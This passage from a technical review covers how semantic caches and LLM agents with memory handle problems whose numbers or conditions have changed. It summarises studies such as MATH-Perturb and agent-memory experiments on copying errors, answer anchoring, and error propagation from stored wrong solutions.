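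In a test with 200 questions, 54 had a valid stored answer and 146 did not. All 146 would have passed the similarity filter alone, but the cache also checked fields and made no false hits. It made 7 needless misses, all on paraphrases that scored too low on similarity. The field checks added about 20 milliseconds, and a hit took 408 milliseconds on average, compared with 3,420 for the full system.

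Rathore and colleagues point out that they built the test around the errors their checks were meant to catch, and that they did not run GPTCache for comparison. The sample is also small. Even if the 146 questions were a random sample, a cache with a 2% false-hit rate would show no false hits about one time in twenty.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler version of this idea. Its cache rejects a match if either question names something that the other doesn't, which separates the iPhone 16 from the iPhone 16 Pro. Comparing the items in each question would not be enough for the tank, because swapping the 8 and the 3 leaves the list of items unchanged. The check also has to record which number is the outflow and which is the inflow.

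*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization* (Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a cache for summary questions to a database, such as total revenue by region for electronics in the first quarter of 2024. The system converts each question into a fixed record of what to add up, how to group it, which filters to apply, and the exact start and end dates. It reuses a result only if the records are identical, rather than similar, so changing one date causes a miss.

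The cache can also adapt a stored result in a few cases where the arithmetic is safe, for example by adding up monthly totals to get a yearly one. On a set of questions that moved between levels of detail, this raised the hit rate from 37% to 80% without any false hits.

On 1,395 test queries, the cache had a hit rate of 82% and no false hits. The simpler caches in the comparison also had no false hits, since they required some form of exact match too, but they had fewer hits. The main risk is in the conversion. Queries already written in SQL, a database language, need no model and take 9 to 16 milliseconds to look up. A question in English needs a model call of about 1.3 seconds the first time it is asked, even if the cache already holds the answer.

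The model can also produce a valid record of the wrong question. GPT-4o-mini correctly converted 44% of 63 deliberately ambiguous questions and 51% of 150 questions written by people for another benchmark. Accepting only conversions in which the model expressed enough confidence raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions to 77% but excluded 63% of them from the cache. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can work out the dates of "last month" without today's date.

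Xin and Abouelseoud tested a check that suits any subject. Their cache has three zones:

- At a similarity of 0.97 or more, it returns the stored answer without a check.
- Between a lower limit (0.80 to 0.95) and 0.97, a small model reads the new question and the stored answer, and the cache returns the answer only if the model's score is high enough.
- Below the lower limit, the question goes to the main language model.

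With a perfect checker, this raised the hit rate by up to 20.6 percentage points on the chatbot questions and 27.9 points on the search queries, compared with a plain threshold at the same error rate. With an ordinary small model as the checker, the gain was 0.9 to 3.1 points on the chatbot questions, and the results on the search queries were worse than the plain threshold's. After training on examples from each dataset, the small model beat the threshold at all 18 settings tested, with best gains of 6.9 points for chatbot questions, 2.3 for search queries and 0.9 for a third dataset. But on several years of customer-support messages, the training became harmful as the traffic changed.

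*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues against checks that make the user wait, because they add a model call to many requests. It presents a cache that checks borderline matches in the background for later use. Xin and Abouelseoud found that a small checker added a modest delay of about 33 milliseconds per check, or 9 to 19 milliseconds averaged over all requests. They did not measure the delay with a large language model as the checker.

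Problems with changed numbers can easily score above 0.97, in the top zone, where matches are not checked. Checking every match would raise the share of chatbot questions checked from 27% to nearly all, and the average delay to about 33 milliseconds. The checker could still accept a wrong answer, because it compares the new question only with the old answer, and "48 minutes" is a plausible answer to a question about a 350-litre tank. To reject it, the checker would have to do the calculation or be given the old question, in which the tank holds 240 litres.

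## Solving a changed problem with the original solution in view

Unlike a semantic cache, most agents with a memory put the old solution in the prompt and let the model solve the new problem, so the model has everything it needs to recompute the answer.

Huang and colleagues ran the closest controlled test of this situation on MATH-Perturb, the set of 279 competition problems they also used to measure retrieval. They gave each model the changed problems twice, once alone and once with the original problem and its correct solution as a demonstration.

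### Simple and hard changes

The original problems come from the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. Every change, simple or hard, alters the answer, so a model that repeats the original answer is always wrong.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three of them picked at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and 10 of these give consecutive seats, one for each choice of the person in the middle. The answer is 10/120, or 1/12. One simple change would be to seat twelve people, and the same method then gives 12/220, or 3/55.

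The hard change in MATH-Perturb keeps the ten people but has the three presenters speak in a specific order. The task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must now sit between the other two. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered ways to pick three people. The second presenter can be any of the ten, and the other two can fill the seats on either side in two ways, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

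Without the original in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly determined that all three people must sit together, but it answered 1/12, which ignores their order. In 20 runs of this problem by Huang and colleagues, the model answered correctly 10 times and made this mistake in 3 of the other 10.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. The hard versions also require more mathematics, so the drop alone does not show that the models reused an old method. Huang and colleagues did not let the models use tools, because a short search program can solve many of the problems. An agent that runs code could check all 720 choices at the round table almost instantly.

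### What the original solution changes

These are the accuracies for six of the models, with and without the original problem and solution in the prompt:

| Model | Simple: alone | Simple: with original | Hard: alone | Hard: with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 77.1% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
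| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6% | 57.0% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 36.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |

On simple changes, where the original method still works, the example helped every model except o1-mini, whose score stayed the same. Designers have this case in mind when they give an agent a memory. But even with the example in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47 of the 279 problems wrong.

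On hard changes, twelve models improved, three stayed level and three got slightly worse. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus gained more than five points. The small net changes hide a lot of movement in both directions, as the counts for three models show:

| Hard changes (of 279) | o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 219 | 108 | 28 |
| Wrong alone, right with the original | 24 | 57 | 20 |
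| Right alone, wrong with the original | 24 | 27 | 18 |
| Right with the original | 219 | 138 | 30 |

The example corrected 24 of o1-mini's answers and made 24 others wrong, so the model's accuracy did not change. Anyone who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that the example had no effect.

Huang and colleagues report these changes as percentages with different denominators, so the figures need some care. They divide the repaired answers by the number of errors *without* the example (24 to 40% for the large models and about 2 to 15% for the small ones), and the broken answers by the number of errors *with* the example (18 to 40% and about 4 to 15%). These figures make it look as though examples mislead large models more than small ones.

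That impression comes from measuring broken answers as a share of all errors. Llama 3.1 8B made 249 errors with the example, and only 18 of them (7%) were on problems it had previously answered correctly. But it had only 28 right answers before, so it lost 64% of them. The same share was 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11% for o1-mini. Across all the models, it ranged from 8 to 47% for the large ones and from 42 to 69% for the small ones.

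The 24 and 27 losses probably overstate how often the original solution misled these two models. A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the round-table problem, so some answers would have changed anyway.

Huang and colleagues also gave 15 of the models a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics instead of the original. The original gave better results in 29 of the 30 comparisons, including 14 of the 15 on hard changes, which is further evidence in favour of memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.5% of the hard changes with the original and 40.9% with a random example. An old solution can still contain useful facts and partial steps when its method no longer works.

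### Old methods more often than old answers

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. By memorisation they mostly mean what this report calls overextended methods, where the model applies a familiar technique without checking that it still fits, or assumes that an old condition still holds.

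Some cases look more like partial substitution. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard version replaces the 4 with 9 and the 2 inside the brackets with 3, and asks only for the smallest n, which is 10. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both 10 and 13, answering the original request for all solutions.

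Huang and colleagues separately counted the wrong answers that matched the original problem's answer. On hard changes, these made up less than 10% of the errors for 15 of the 18 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (10 of 61 errors), o1-mini (9 of 60) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (13 of 92). On simple changes, the share was at most 8.3% for any model, and o1-mini had no such errors.

Even this count overstates literal copying. Claude's answer of 1/12 to the round-table problem matches the original answer, but Claude reached it through new reasoning that dropped a condition. Of all the responses with matching answers, Huang and colleagues found only one that repeated the wording of the model's response to the original problem.

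This evidence suggests that overextending the method is a more common error than value copying. However, both the inspection and the count used answers that the models gave without the original in view, so they measure what the models remembered from training. Copying might be more common when the stored answer is a few lines above the question. The results of the one-shot experiment give the number of wrong answers, but not the types of error.

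### Tests on newer models

MATH-Perturb tested no models newer than December 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 would solve far more of its problems unaided. Later experiments address some of the same questions.

*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) uses the 115 MATH-Perturb problems from the test portion of MATH. It labels the problem-solving moves in each solution and compares how often each move occurs in solutions to the original and changed versions. All six models did worse on hard changes than on simple ones, but their mix of moves also differed more from the original on the hard changes. The models were therefore adjusting their approach when the problem required it, though often not well enough. A lower score on hard changes doesn't prove that a model just reused the old method.

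Newer models still rarely repeat the old answer when nothing is retrieved. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gave a Gemini model grade-school problems in several languages, then edited the numbers. The new answer typically matched the old one less than 10% of the time. When the researchers reworded a problem but kept its numbers, the answers often matched more than 95% of the time, as they should.

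The closest test in which models were shown solved problems gave worse results than MATH-Perturb. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. For each question, they used similarity search to retrieve solved problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

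Wang and colleagues describe models that treated the new question as the old one and copied steps from the old solution, sometimes along with its conclusion. In one case, the example forbade choosing two adjacent items. The new problem forbade choosing a chair only if both of its neighbours were also chosen, so chairs 1 and 2 could both be chosen if chair 3 was not. The model applied the stricter old rule.

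Another of their cases is less convincing. The example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in the odd and even positions of a new number, which had to be divisible by 22, also add up to 18 each. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion the model copied is true if the number uses each of those digits once, because divisibility by 11 then requires that split.

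The results probably differ from MATH-Perturb's because the examples were different. Huang and colleagues always supplied the original version of the changed problem, with a short solution, while Wang and colleagues supplied whatever their search found, with a long solution. Wang and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may not show the same losses.

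In the first remedy tested, the model writes its working with the example in view. A program then deletes the example and prompts the model for a final answer based only on the question and the working. This worked better than leaving the example in place but worse than giving no example.

A longer version did better. The model first lists what the two problems share, where they differ, and which techniques should carry over. It then solves the new problem from those notes without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME 2025 this way, up from 34% with no example. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems.

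### Why a model copies from its prompt

Every demonstration in these experiments was correct, so the harm is harder to explain than if the examples had contained mistakes. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they define as the error rate without the example minus the error rate with it. On the hard changes, usefulness is about 11 points (61.3 − 50.5) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for o1-mini.

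Qiu and colleagues edited the examples but not the questions to show that a correct example can be worse than none. In a test on film reviews, they changed sentences such as "I can say this film is wonderful" to "I can't say" and switched the label from positive to negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score with no examples. They found a similar drop on arithmetic problems after adding irrelevant numbers to the examples, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. The drop was larger with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of edited examples.

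Their explanation is that a model learns from an example how to get from question to answer, and also infers what sort of question to expect and which details matter. The original round-table solution, for instance, counts the selections "without regard to order", which is correct for the original problem but wrong for the hard version.

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) looked for the source of copying inside the model in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*. In one task, the model has to infer a rule from examples. If the prompt pairs New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, the answer for Florida is 3, because the rule is to count vowels. They define a copying error as a wrong answer that already appears in the examples, here 1 or 2. On three other simple tasks, such as converting capital letters to lowercase, most of the errors made by three small models were copying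 errors.

To find the neurons responsible for copying, Ali and colleagues used vowel-counting prompts on which a model had copied an answer. They raised each neuron's value from zero to its actual level in 20 steps and added up how much this shifted the probabilities between the copied answers and the right one. They then switched off the 1 to 10% of neurons in a single layer with the highest totals.

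Switching off these neurons helped on tasks that weren't used to choose them. With one example of a letter being capitalized, OPT-350M's score rose from 24% to 51% and GPT2-Small's from 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of random neurons gave 23% and 34%. With four examples, the models already scored at least 92%, so there was little left to gain. These models were small even for 2024. A count of vowels also has so few plausible values that some "copied" answers were probably wrong guesses.

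Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which copying and following the rules always lead to different answers. The prompt assigns endings to made-up words:

- "small" adds -il and "big" adds -or
- "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak

It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". The correct answer under the rules is wug-or-nak. A model that copies the closest example gives wug-or-um, which has the new word but keeps an old ending, an error this report calls partial substitution.

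The researchers measured how strongly each model favours the copied form over the right one:

P(copy) = p_copied / (p_copied + p_right)

Of 17 models, six scored 0.70 or more and eight scored 0.30 or less. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B scored 0.80, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, scored 0.09.

Yang and colleagues then blocked the model's attention to a few chosen words as it answered, without deleting them from the prompt. Attention is the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of the prompt as it writes. Pythia-2.8B normally assigns the copied form about 8 times the probability of the right one. When the researchers blocked attention to the misleading ending (-um) in the closest example, the right form became about 13 times as likely as the copied one.

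Qwen3-8B normally gives the right form a probability several thousand times that of the copy. When the researchers blocked the word "many" in the question, the copy became about 4 times as likely as the right form. In both models, a single short stretch of the prompt determined which answer was more likely. The models that copied depended more on the old example, while those that answered correctly depended more on the new value.

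Saved versions of the model OLMo-2-7B show how this develops during training. The requested value became more influential than the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training text. But the model did not beat chance at picking the right form out of four until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not reliably write that form unaided until even later.

To suppress copying in a small model, Yang and colleagues penalised the attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that favoured the copied answer, until those heads put almost no attention on the misleading ending. The model still never produced the right form. But when documents that define such endings and then ask about them made up 3% of the training text, SmolLM2-1.7B's P(copy) fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model learned to write the right form almost every time.

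The difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the gains from switching off neurons. Models that turn letters into capitals 92% of the time with four examples already have the skill, and copying may only interfere with it. A model that cannot work out the new answer will still be unable to solve the problem when it is prevented from copying. If the same holds for larger systems, an agent will rarely copy the answer to the 240-litre tank problem, because it can easily divide 350 by 7. The risk of copying would be greatest on problems near the limit of the agent's ability, where a stored solution also looks most helpful.

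### Overriding a right answer

Sometimes a model works out the right answer and then discards it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *REVERSEMATH*, where they reversed problems by hiding one number, supplying the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. Reversing the tank problem this way would give a tank that starts with 240 litres, drains at 8 litres a minute and empties in 48 minutes, and the model would have to find how many litres a minute the tap adds. The answer is 3.

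They call it "answer anchoring" when a model gives the original answer anyway, which here would be 48. In one of their problems, the original answer was 20 and the reversed answer was −1. The model correctly computed 100 − 101 = −1, but then rejected that result because a number of feet cannot be negative. It got back to the original answer by writing 100 − |−1| = 20, although that expression equals 99.

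The error was rare. Across 20 open models, the answer to a reversed problem matched the original answer in 0.2 to 2.9% of cases, depending on the source of the problems. The rate was 5.7% for a cruder version that left the original question in the text beside the new one, and 1.8% for problems in which only surface details such as names and numbers had changed. Most of the matching answers did not contain bad arithmetic like the example above.

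Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models remember the original answers from training, because the rate was lower for newer sets of problems, though they call this evidence suggestive. The models could also have picked up the answers from the prompt, since a reversed problem states the original answer as one of its facts. The model that wrote 20, for example, had that number in its prompt. An agent with a stored case also has the original answer in view. Checking the final answer against the model's own working would catch this error.

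### Training on contrasting examples

If practice determines how a model uses its prompt, training could teach it when to rely on an example. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which each prompt contains up to five solved examples. It compared three ways of choosing those examples for four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Models trained with random examples learned the task but stopped using examples. When given a closely related example, they did worse than models trained with no examples. Models trained with the most similar examples used related cases well but were generally weaker when none was available. They were also somewhat more likely to copy.

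The third method mixes the two, using a setting p that worked well anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5:

1. For a share 1 − p of the training prompts, choose all the examples at random.
2. For a share p/2, choose the most similar ones.
3. For the remaining p/2, choose one example with a preference for similar ones and the rest at random.
4. In some prompts of the first two kinds, replace one example with a paraphrase of the new question and its correct answer.

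A model trained on this mixture sees relevant and irrelevant examples side by side, so it has to tell them apart. It was among the best at every level of similarity in translation, writing database queries and converting sentences into formal commands.

Malu and colleagues tested for blind copying by shuffling the answers in a prompt so that no question kept its own. One of these questions paraphrased the new one. A model that selects answers by relevance should give the answer now following the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may give any of the others. The tendency to copy fell during training with random or mixed examples, and was higher after training with similar ones. Real prompts don't look like this, and the researchers treat the setup only as a stress test.

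They did not try the method on tasks that need much reasoning, and it may not suit problems whose numbers have changed. The closest examples in the mixture are paraphrases with the same answer as the new question, so the training rewards a model for repeating the answer of a near-duplicate. In the tank problem, that would be value copying, because the model has to distinguish two problems that look almost identical but have different answers.

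Zhao and colleagues came closer to that contrast when they trained four small models on 1,000 grade-school problems together with their reversed versions. In most comparisons this beat training on the same problems twice, usually by less than three points. But each prompt contained only one problem, so the models never practised solving one version with the other's solution in view.

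## Stored mistakes repeated on similar problems

The original solutions in MATH-Perturb were all correct, but an agent that saves its own work may save a wrong solution. It can then repeat the mistake on every similar problem for which it retrieves that solution.

### Misleading by similarity

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes an early measurement of this effect. The researchers wanted a model to write the solved examples in its own prompt so that people wouldn't have to. They tested a version of GPT-3, far weaker than the models of 2026, on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. With no examples and an instruction to think step by step, the model got 128 problems wrong.

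The researchers then placed eight examples before each problem. Each example was another problem from the same set with the model's own solution, right or wrong. They chose the examples either by taking the eight closest problems in a similarity search or at random. Of the 128 problems the model had got wrong without examples, 46.9% stayed wrong with similar examples and 25.8% with random ones.

Both kinds of example raised overall accuracy, from 78.7% to 82.8% with similar examples and 86.2% with random ones. Converting the percentages into counts shows where the difference arose:

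| Wrong answers (of 600) | No examples | Similar examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also wrong with no examples | 128 | 60 | 33 |
| Right with no examples | – | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 128 | 103 | 83 |

Similar examples turned slightly fewer right answers into wrong ones than random examples did. They did worse overall only because they corrected fewer of the problems the model got wrong on its own. Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity".

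In one test problem, a chef needs to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked 8. Each takes 9 minutes, and the question is how long the rest will take. Seven remain, so the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The search returned nearly identical problems with different numbers. In one, the chef had cooked 5 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. The model's own solution to that problem correctly found 48 minutes for the remaining 8, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78. Another retrieved solution misread "the rest" in the same way.

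With these examples in its prompt, the model answered 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135 minutes, the time for all 15 potatoes. With random examples it correctly answered 63, although one of those examples also contained a mistake, about the price of a restaurant meal. The wrong answer uses only the new problem's numbers, so it involves no value copying or partial substitution. The model had also misread "the rest" without them, so the similar examples reinforced the error rather than creating it.

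Similar examples did better than random ones when people had written the solutions. On two other sets of problems, the model scored 48.0% with similar examples against 47.6% with random ones, and 39.7% against 36.2%. These gaps are only about five and nine problems, and the problems differ from MultiArith's, so the counts above are stronger evidence that the mistakes caused the harm.

### Examples from different clusters

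Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight clusters by their embeddings. The model's mistakes were concentrated, and in one cluster it got 52.3% of the problems wrong. If similarity search takes all eight examples from that cluster, about four will be wrong on average, often in similar ways.

Their remedy, Auto-CoT, takes one example from each cluster. It starts with the problem nearest the cluster's centre and moves outwards until it finds a short problem whose solution has at most five steps. If all the wrong solutions lie in one cluster, at most one of the eight examples can be wrong. Wrong solutions also tend to be long, so the limits on length cut the average number of wrong examples for MultiArith from 1.3 to 0.3.

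Auto-CoT scored 92.0% on MultiArith, about the same as the 91.7% for examples written by people. Its accuracy stayed fairly high when half the examples were wrong, as long as the examples came from different clusters. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the human-written examples, accuracy fell to 17.0%, so an example whose answer doesn't follow from its working may be worse than one whose wrong answer does.

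They also tried a version that resembles an agent's memory. Problems arrived 30 at a time, and the program saved the model's solutions without checking them, then drew varied examples from the growing collection. From the second batch on, accuracy was similar to that with human-written examples. A memory of unchecked solutions therefore doesn't necessarily get worse as it grows, at least over 600 easy problems.

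The drawback of varied examples is that the agent loses much of the benefit of having a memory. If it picks one case from each cluster, it will probably not see the 240-litre tank problem when it has to solve the 350-litre one.

Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, took another approach, which they call ECHO. It chooses examples much as Auto-CoT does, then improves their solutions:

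1. Pick one example and set its solution aside.
2. Have the model solve that problem again, with the other examples in the prompt.
3. Replace the old solution with the new one.
4. Repeat until every example has a new solution, which completes one round.

One example asks how many wrappers Danny had at first if he found 30 and now has 57. The model originally added the numbers and got 87. After one round it subtracted and correctly got 27. But the procedure doesn't check solutions against the correct answers, and after 32 rounds the model got it wrong again, answering 44.

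Jin and Lu then compared examples from the test problem's own cluster, random examples, and one example from each cluster. Unlike Auto-CoT, ECHO generally did better as the examples became more similar to the problem. However, random examples did best after a single round, and Jin and Lu warn that very similar examples can make the model follow one pattern too closely. The result still fits with the earlier one, because a similar example is risky when its solution is likely to be wrong, and improving the solution reduces that risk.

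Both effects are now small on school arithmetic. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, solved 92.3% of a set of grade-school problems when given no examples, 91.9% with Auto-CoT and 92.4% with ECHO. Mistakes copied from examples matter more on tasks that a model still often gets wrong.

### Three agents with growing memories

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied such tasks over long runs. They tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

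- *Health records.* The agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions from a hospital database. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four stored cases for each.
- *Driving.* The agent plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one case for each. A plan succeeds if its average distance from the true path is less than 2.5 metres.
- *Network intrusion.* The agent identifies the type of attack from measurements of network traffic. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three cases for each.

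Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored cases. The researchers compared four rules for adding to them. A fixed memory never grows. Another rule saves everything. A third saves a case if an LLM approves of it, and the strictest saves a case only if its output agrees with the known right answer, which stands in for a human check. These are the success rates, with the final number of stored cases in brackets:

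| What the agent saves | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| What an LLM approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| What matches the truth | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

For health records and driving, saving everything was worse than saving nothing. For network intrusion, it made no real difference. The strict check gave the best result in all three.

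The driving results show most clearly that the quality of stored cases matters, not just their number. The LLM filter and the strict check left the agent with almost the same number of cases, but its success rates differed by about 14 percentage points. With the LLM filter, the agent did worse than with its original 180 cases. The filter had a lenient prompt and accepted small forward movements as long as the car stayed on the road and hit nothing.

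In the health records test, the "LLM filter" was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The agent saved about 1,780 new cases but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new cases must have been wrong. Accuracy was still almost twice what it was with the fixed memory. Unfinished runs may therefore be especially bad examples, while a completed program with a wrong result can still contain useful code.

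### Experience following

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience following: the more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved case, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. As the memory grows, it is more likely to contain a close match, so the agent follows its stored cases more closely. This helps if the stored outputs are good and does harm if they are bad.

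For the health records agent, the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the tasks were and a code plagiarism detector to measure how similar the outputs were. As the memory grew, the two similarities tended to rise together. The researchers found the same pattern with the other two agents, and with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the driving task.

This correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. Similar problems usually have similar correct solutions, so an agent that solved every problem from scratch would also show experience following. Code for the 350-litre tank looks almost the same as code for the 240-litre tank, whether it returns the correct 50 minutes or the old 48. The published curves also plot running averages, and any two quantities that rise as a memory fills will appear correlated. For driving, the appendix describes output similarity as a comparison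 with the true path, not the stored one, so it would measure accuracy.

Closeness to a stored case can't by itself identify an error. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports a robot's 20 attempts to tighten a nut with the help of a fixed memory. In all six failures and all 14 successes, more than half of the robot's movements ended near a position recorded in memory.

### How a wrong answer returns to memory

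Xiong and colleagues ran a better test of cause and effect with the driving agent. They let it retrieve the same cases as before but replaced the path stored in each case with the true one, so any difference in performance came from the stored paths.

The agent did better with the true paths from the start. When it saved everything or relied on the LLM filter, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened during the run. With the strict check, the original version started behind the corrected one, gradually caught up, and slightly overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks. In a separate test, random errors in the initial paths made performance drop quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent added nothing to its memory.

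The widening gap is consistent with a feedback loop that Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. The agent retrieves a wrong case, repeats its mistake and saves the result as a new case. It can then retrieve either case in later tasks. In the tank example, an agent that ignores the inflow would store answers of 30 minutes for the first tank and 29 minutes for the second, so its memory would hold two wrong solutions that appear to confirm each other.

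A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent answers wrongly 20% of the time after retrieving a correct case and 90% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. If a share x of the cases it retrieves are wrong, its error rate is

0.2(1 − x) + 0.9x = 0.2 + 0.7x

An agent that starts with only correct cases has an error rate of 20%. If it saves every answer, the share of stored cases that are wrong, x, grows. This raises the error rate, which makes x grow further. The growth stops when x equals the error rate, so x = 0.2 + 0.7x, which gives an x of about 67%. If the agent saved only correct answers, its error rate would stay at 20%.

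Real memories may not decline this far. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, cite reports of agents that came to perform worse than they did with no memory as they updated their memories. But in their own runs of 5,000 crafting tasks with two models, three memories of limited size showed no collapse. A fourth failed because the agent put all of it into every prompt until it no longer fitted. They ran each setup only once, with the tasks in one order, and say they can't rule out a gradual decline.

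### Deleting cases by their later results

A check before saving can't catch every bad case, so Xiong and colleagues also tested deletion. Their main method judges a case by what happened after the agent retrieved it. The agent deletes case i if

r_i > n and (1/r_i) Σ Φ(q_m, e_m) ≤ β

Here r_i is the number of later tasks that retrieved the case, and the sum covers those tasks. Φ scores the agent's output e_m on task q_m as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum n keeps the agent from judging a case on too few results, and β is the lowest acceptable average.

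For health records with the strict check, n was 5 and β was 0.7. If the agent had retrieved a case for six later tasks and succeeded on four, the case would average 0.67 and the agent would delete it. With five successes, the case would average 0.83 and the agent would keep it. For driving, the score was the distance from the true path, so the agent deleted cases with a high average.

The same evaluator decided which cases to save and which to delete. The effect depended heavily on its quality:

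| Evaluator | Deletion by later results | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the truth | No | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Match with the truth | Yes | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| LLM | No | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| LLM | Yes | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting stored cases helped all three agents when the evaluator was strict. When an LLM was the evaluator, deletion made little difference to the health records result but lowered the driving result by 3 points and the network intrusion result by more than 7. An evaluator that misjudges results can cause an agent to store bad cases and later delete good ones.

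A good case can get a low score even when the evaluator is accurate. The health records agent retrieves four cases at a time, so one misleading case lowers the average scores of the other three. A good case can also score badly because the agent retrieves it for hard problems.

Deleting cases that the agent rarely retrieves is simpler and needs no evaluator. With the strict check on what to save, this cut the health records memory from 1,012 cases to 302 without reducing accuracy. Also deleting cases based on later results left 248 cases and gave 42.9% accuracy, the best result for that agent. (The paper's combined formula would delete a case only if it failed both tests, but the memory's small size suggests that failing either was enough.) Even when limited to 100 cases, the agent did better than with its original 100.

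Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that it may be too late to delete a faulty case once the agent has drawn general lessons from it, because those lessons can repeat the error.

### Correct cases that still mislead

With the strict check, nearly all the saved health records cases had correct answers, but removing some of them still raised accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted cases were about as similar to the new tasks as the other cases were, but the agent's outputs were much less similar to the outputs in the deleted cases. They call this "misaligned experience replay". In the version of their paper published in 2026, they say that cases which seem correct can have "limited or even misleading value".

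Their experiments don't show how many of these cases misled the agent because of changed values. A new hospital question may differ from the stored one in its patient, dates, required tables and calculation all at once, and the researchers did not separate these differences. Every setup retrieved something, so there is no baseline without memory.

*GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek H S and Krishnan, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of changed numbers. It tested two Qwen models on difficult competition problems, giving them one correctly solved example. When the example was the same problem or a paraphrase of it, accuracy rose by 12 to 13.5 points for the smaller model and 22.5 to 28.5 points for the larger one. When the example used the same method with different numbers, accuracy fell by 4.1 and 3.6 points. Those drops are small enough to be chance, but neither model showed the gains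 it had made with near-duplicates. Shekar and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving answers rather than learning methods.

This seems to conflict with MATH-Perturb, where most models did better on problems with changed numbers when they had the original solution. Shekar and colleagues' examples were probably less closely related, because they used separate problems with an average similarity of only 0.72 rather than lightly edited versions of one problem. Both of their models were also fairly small, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

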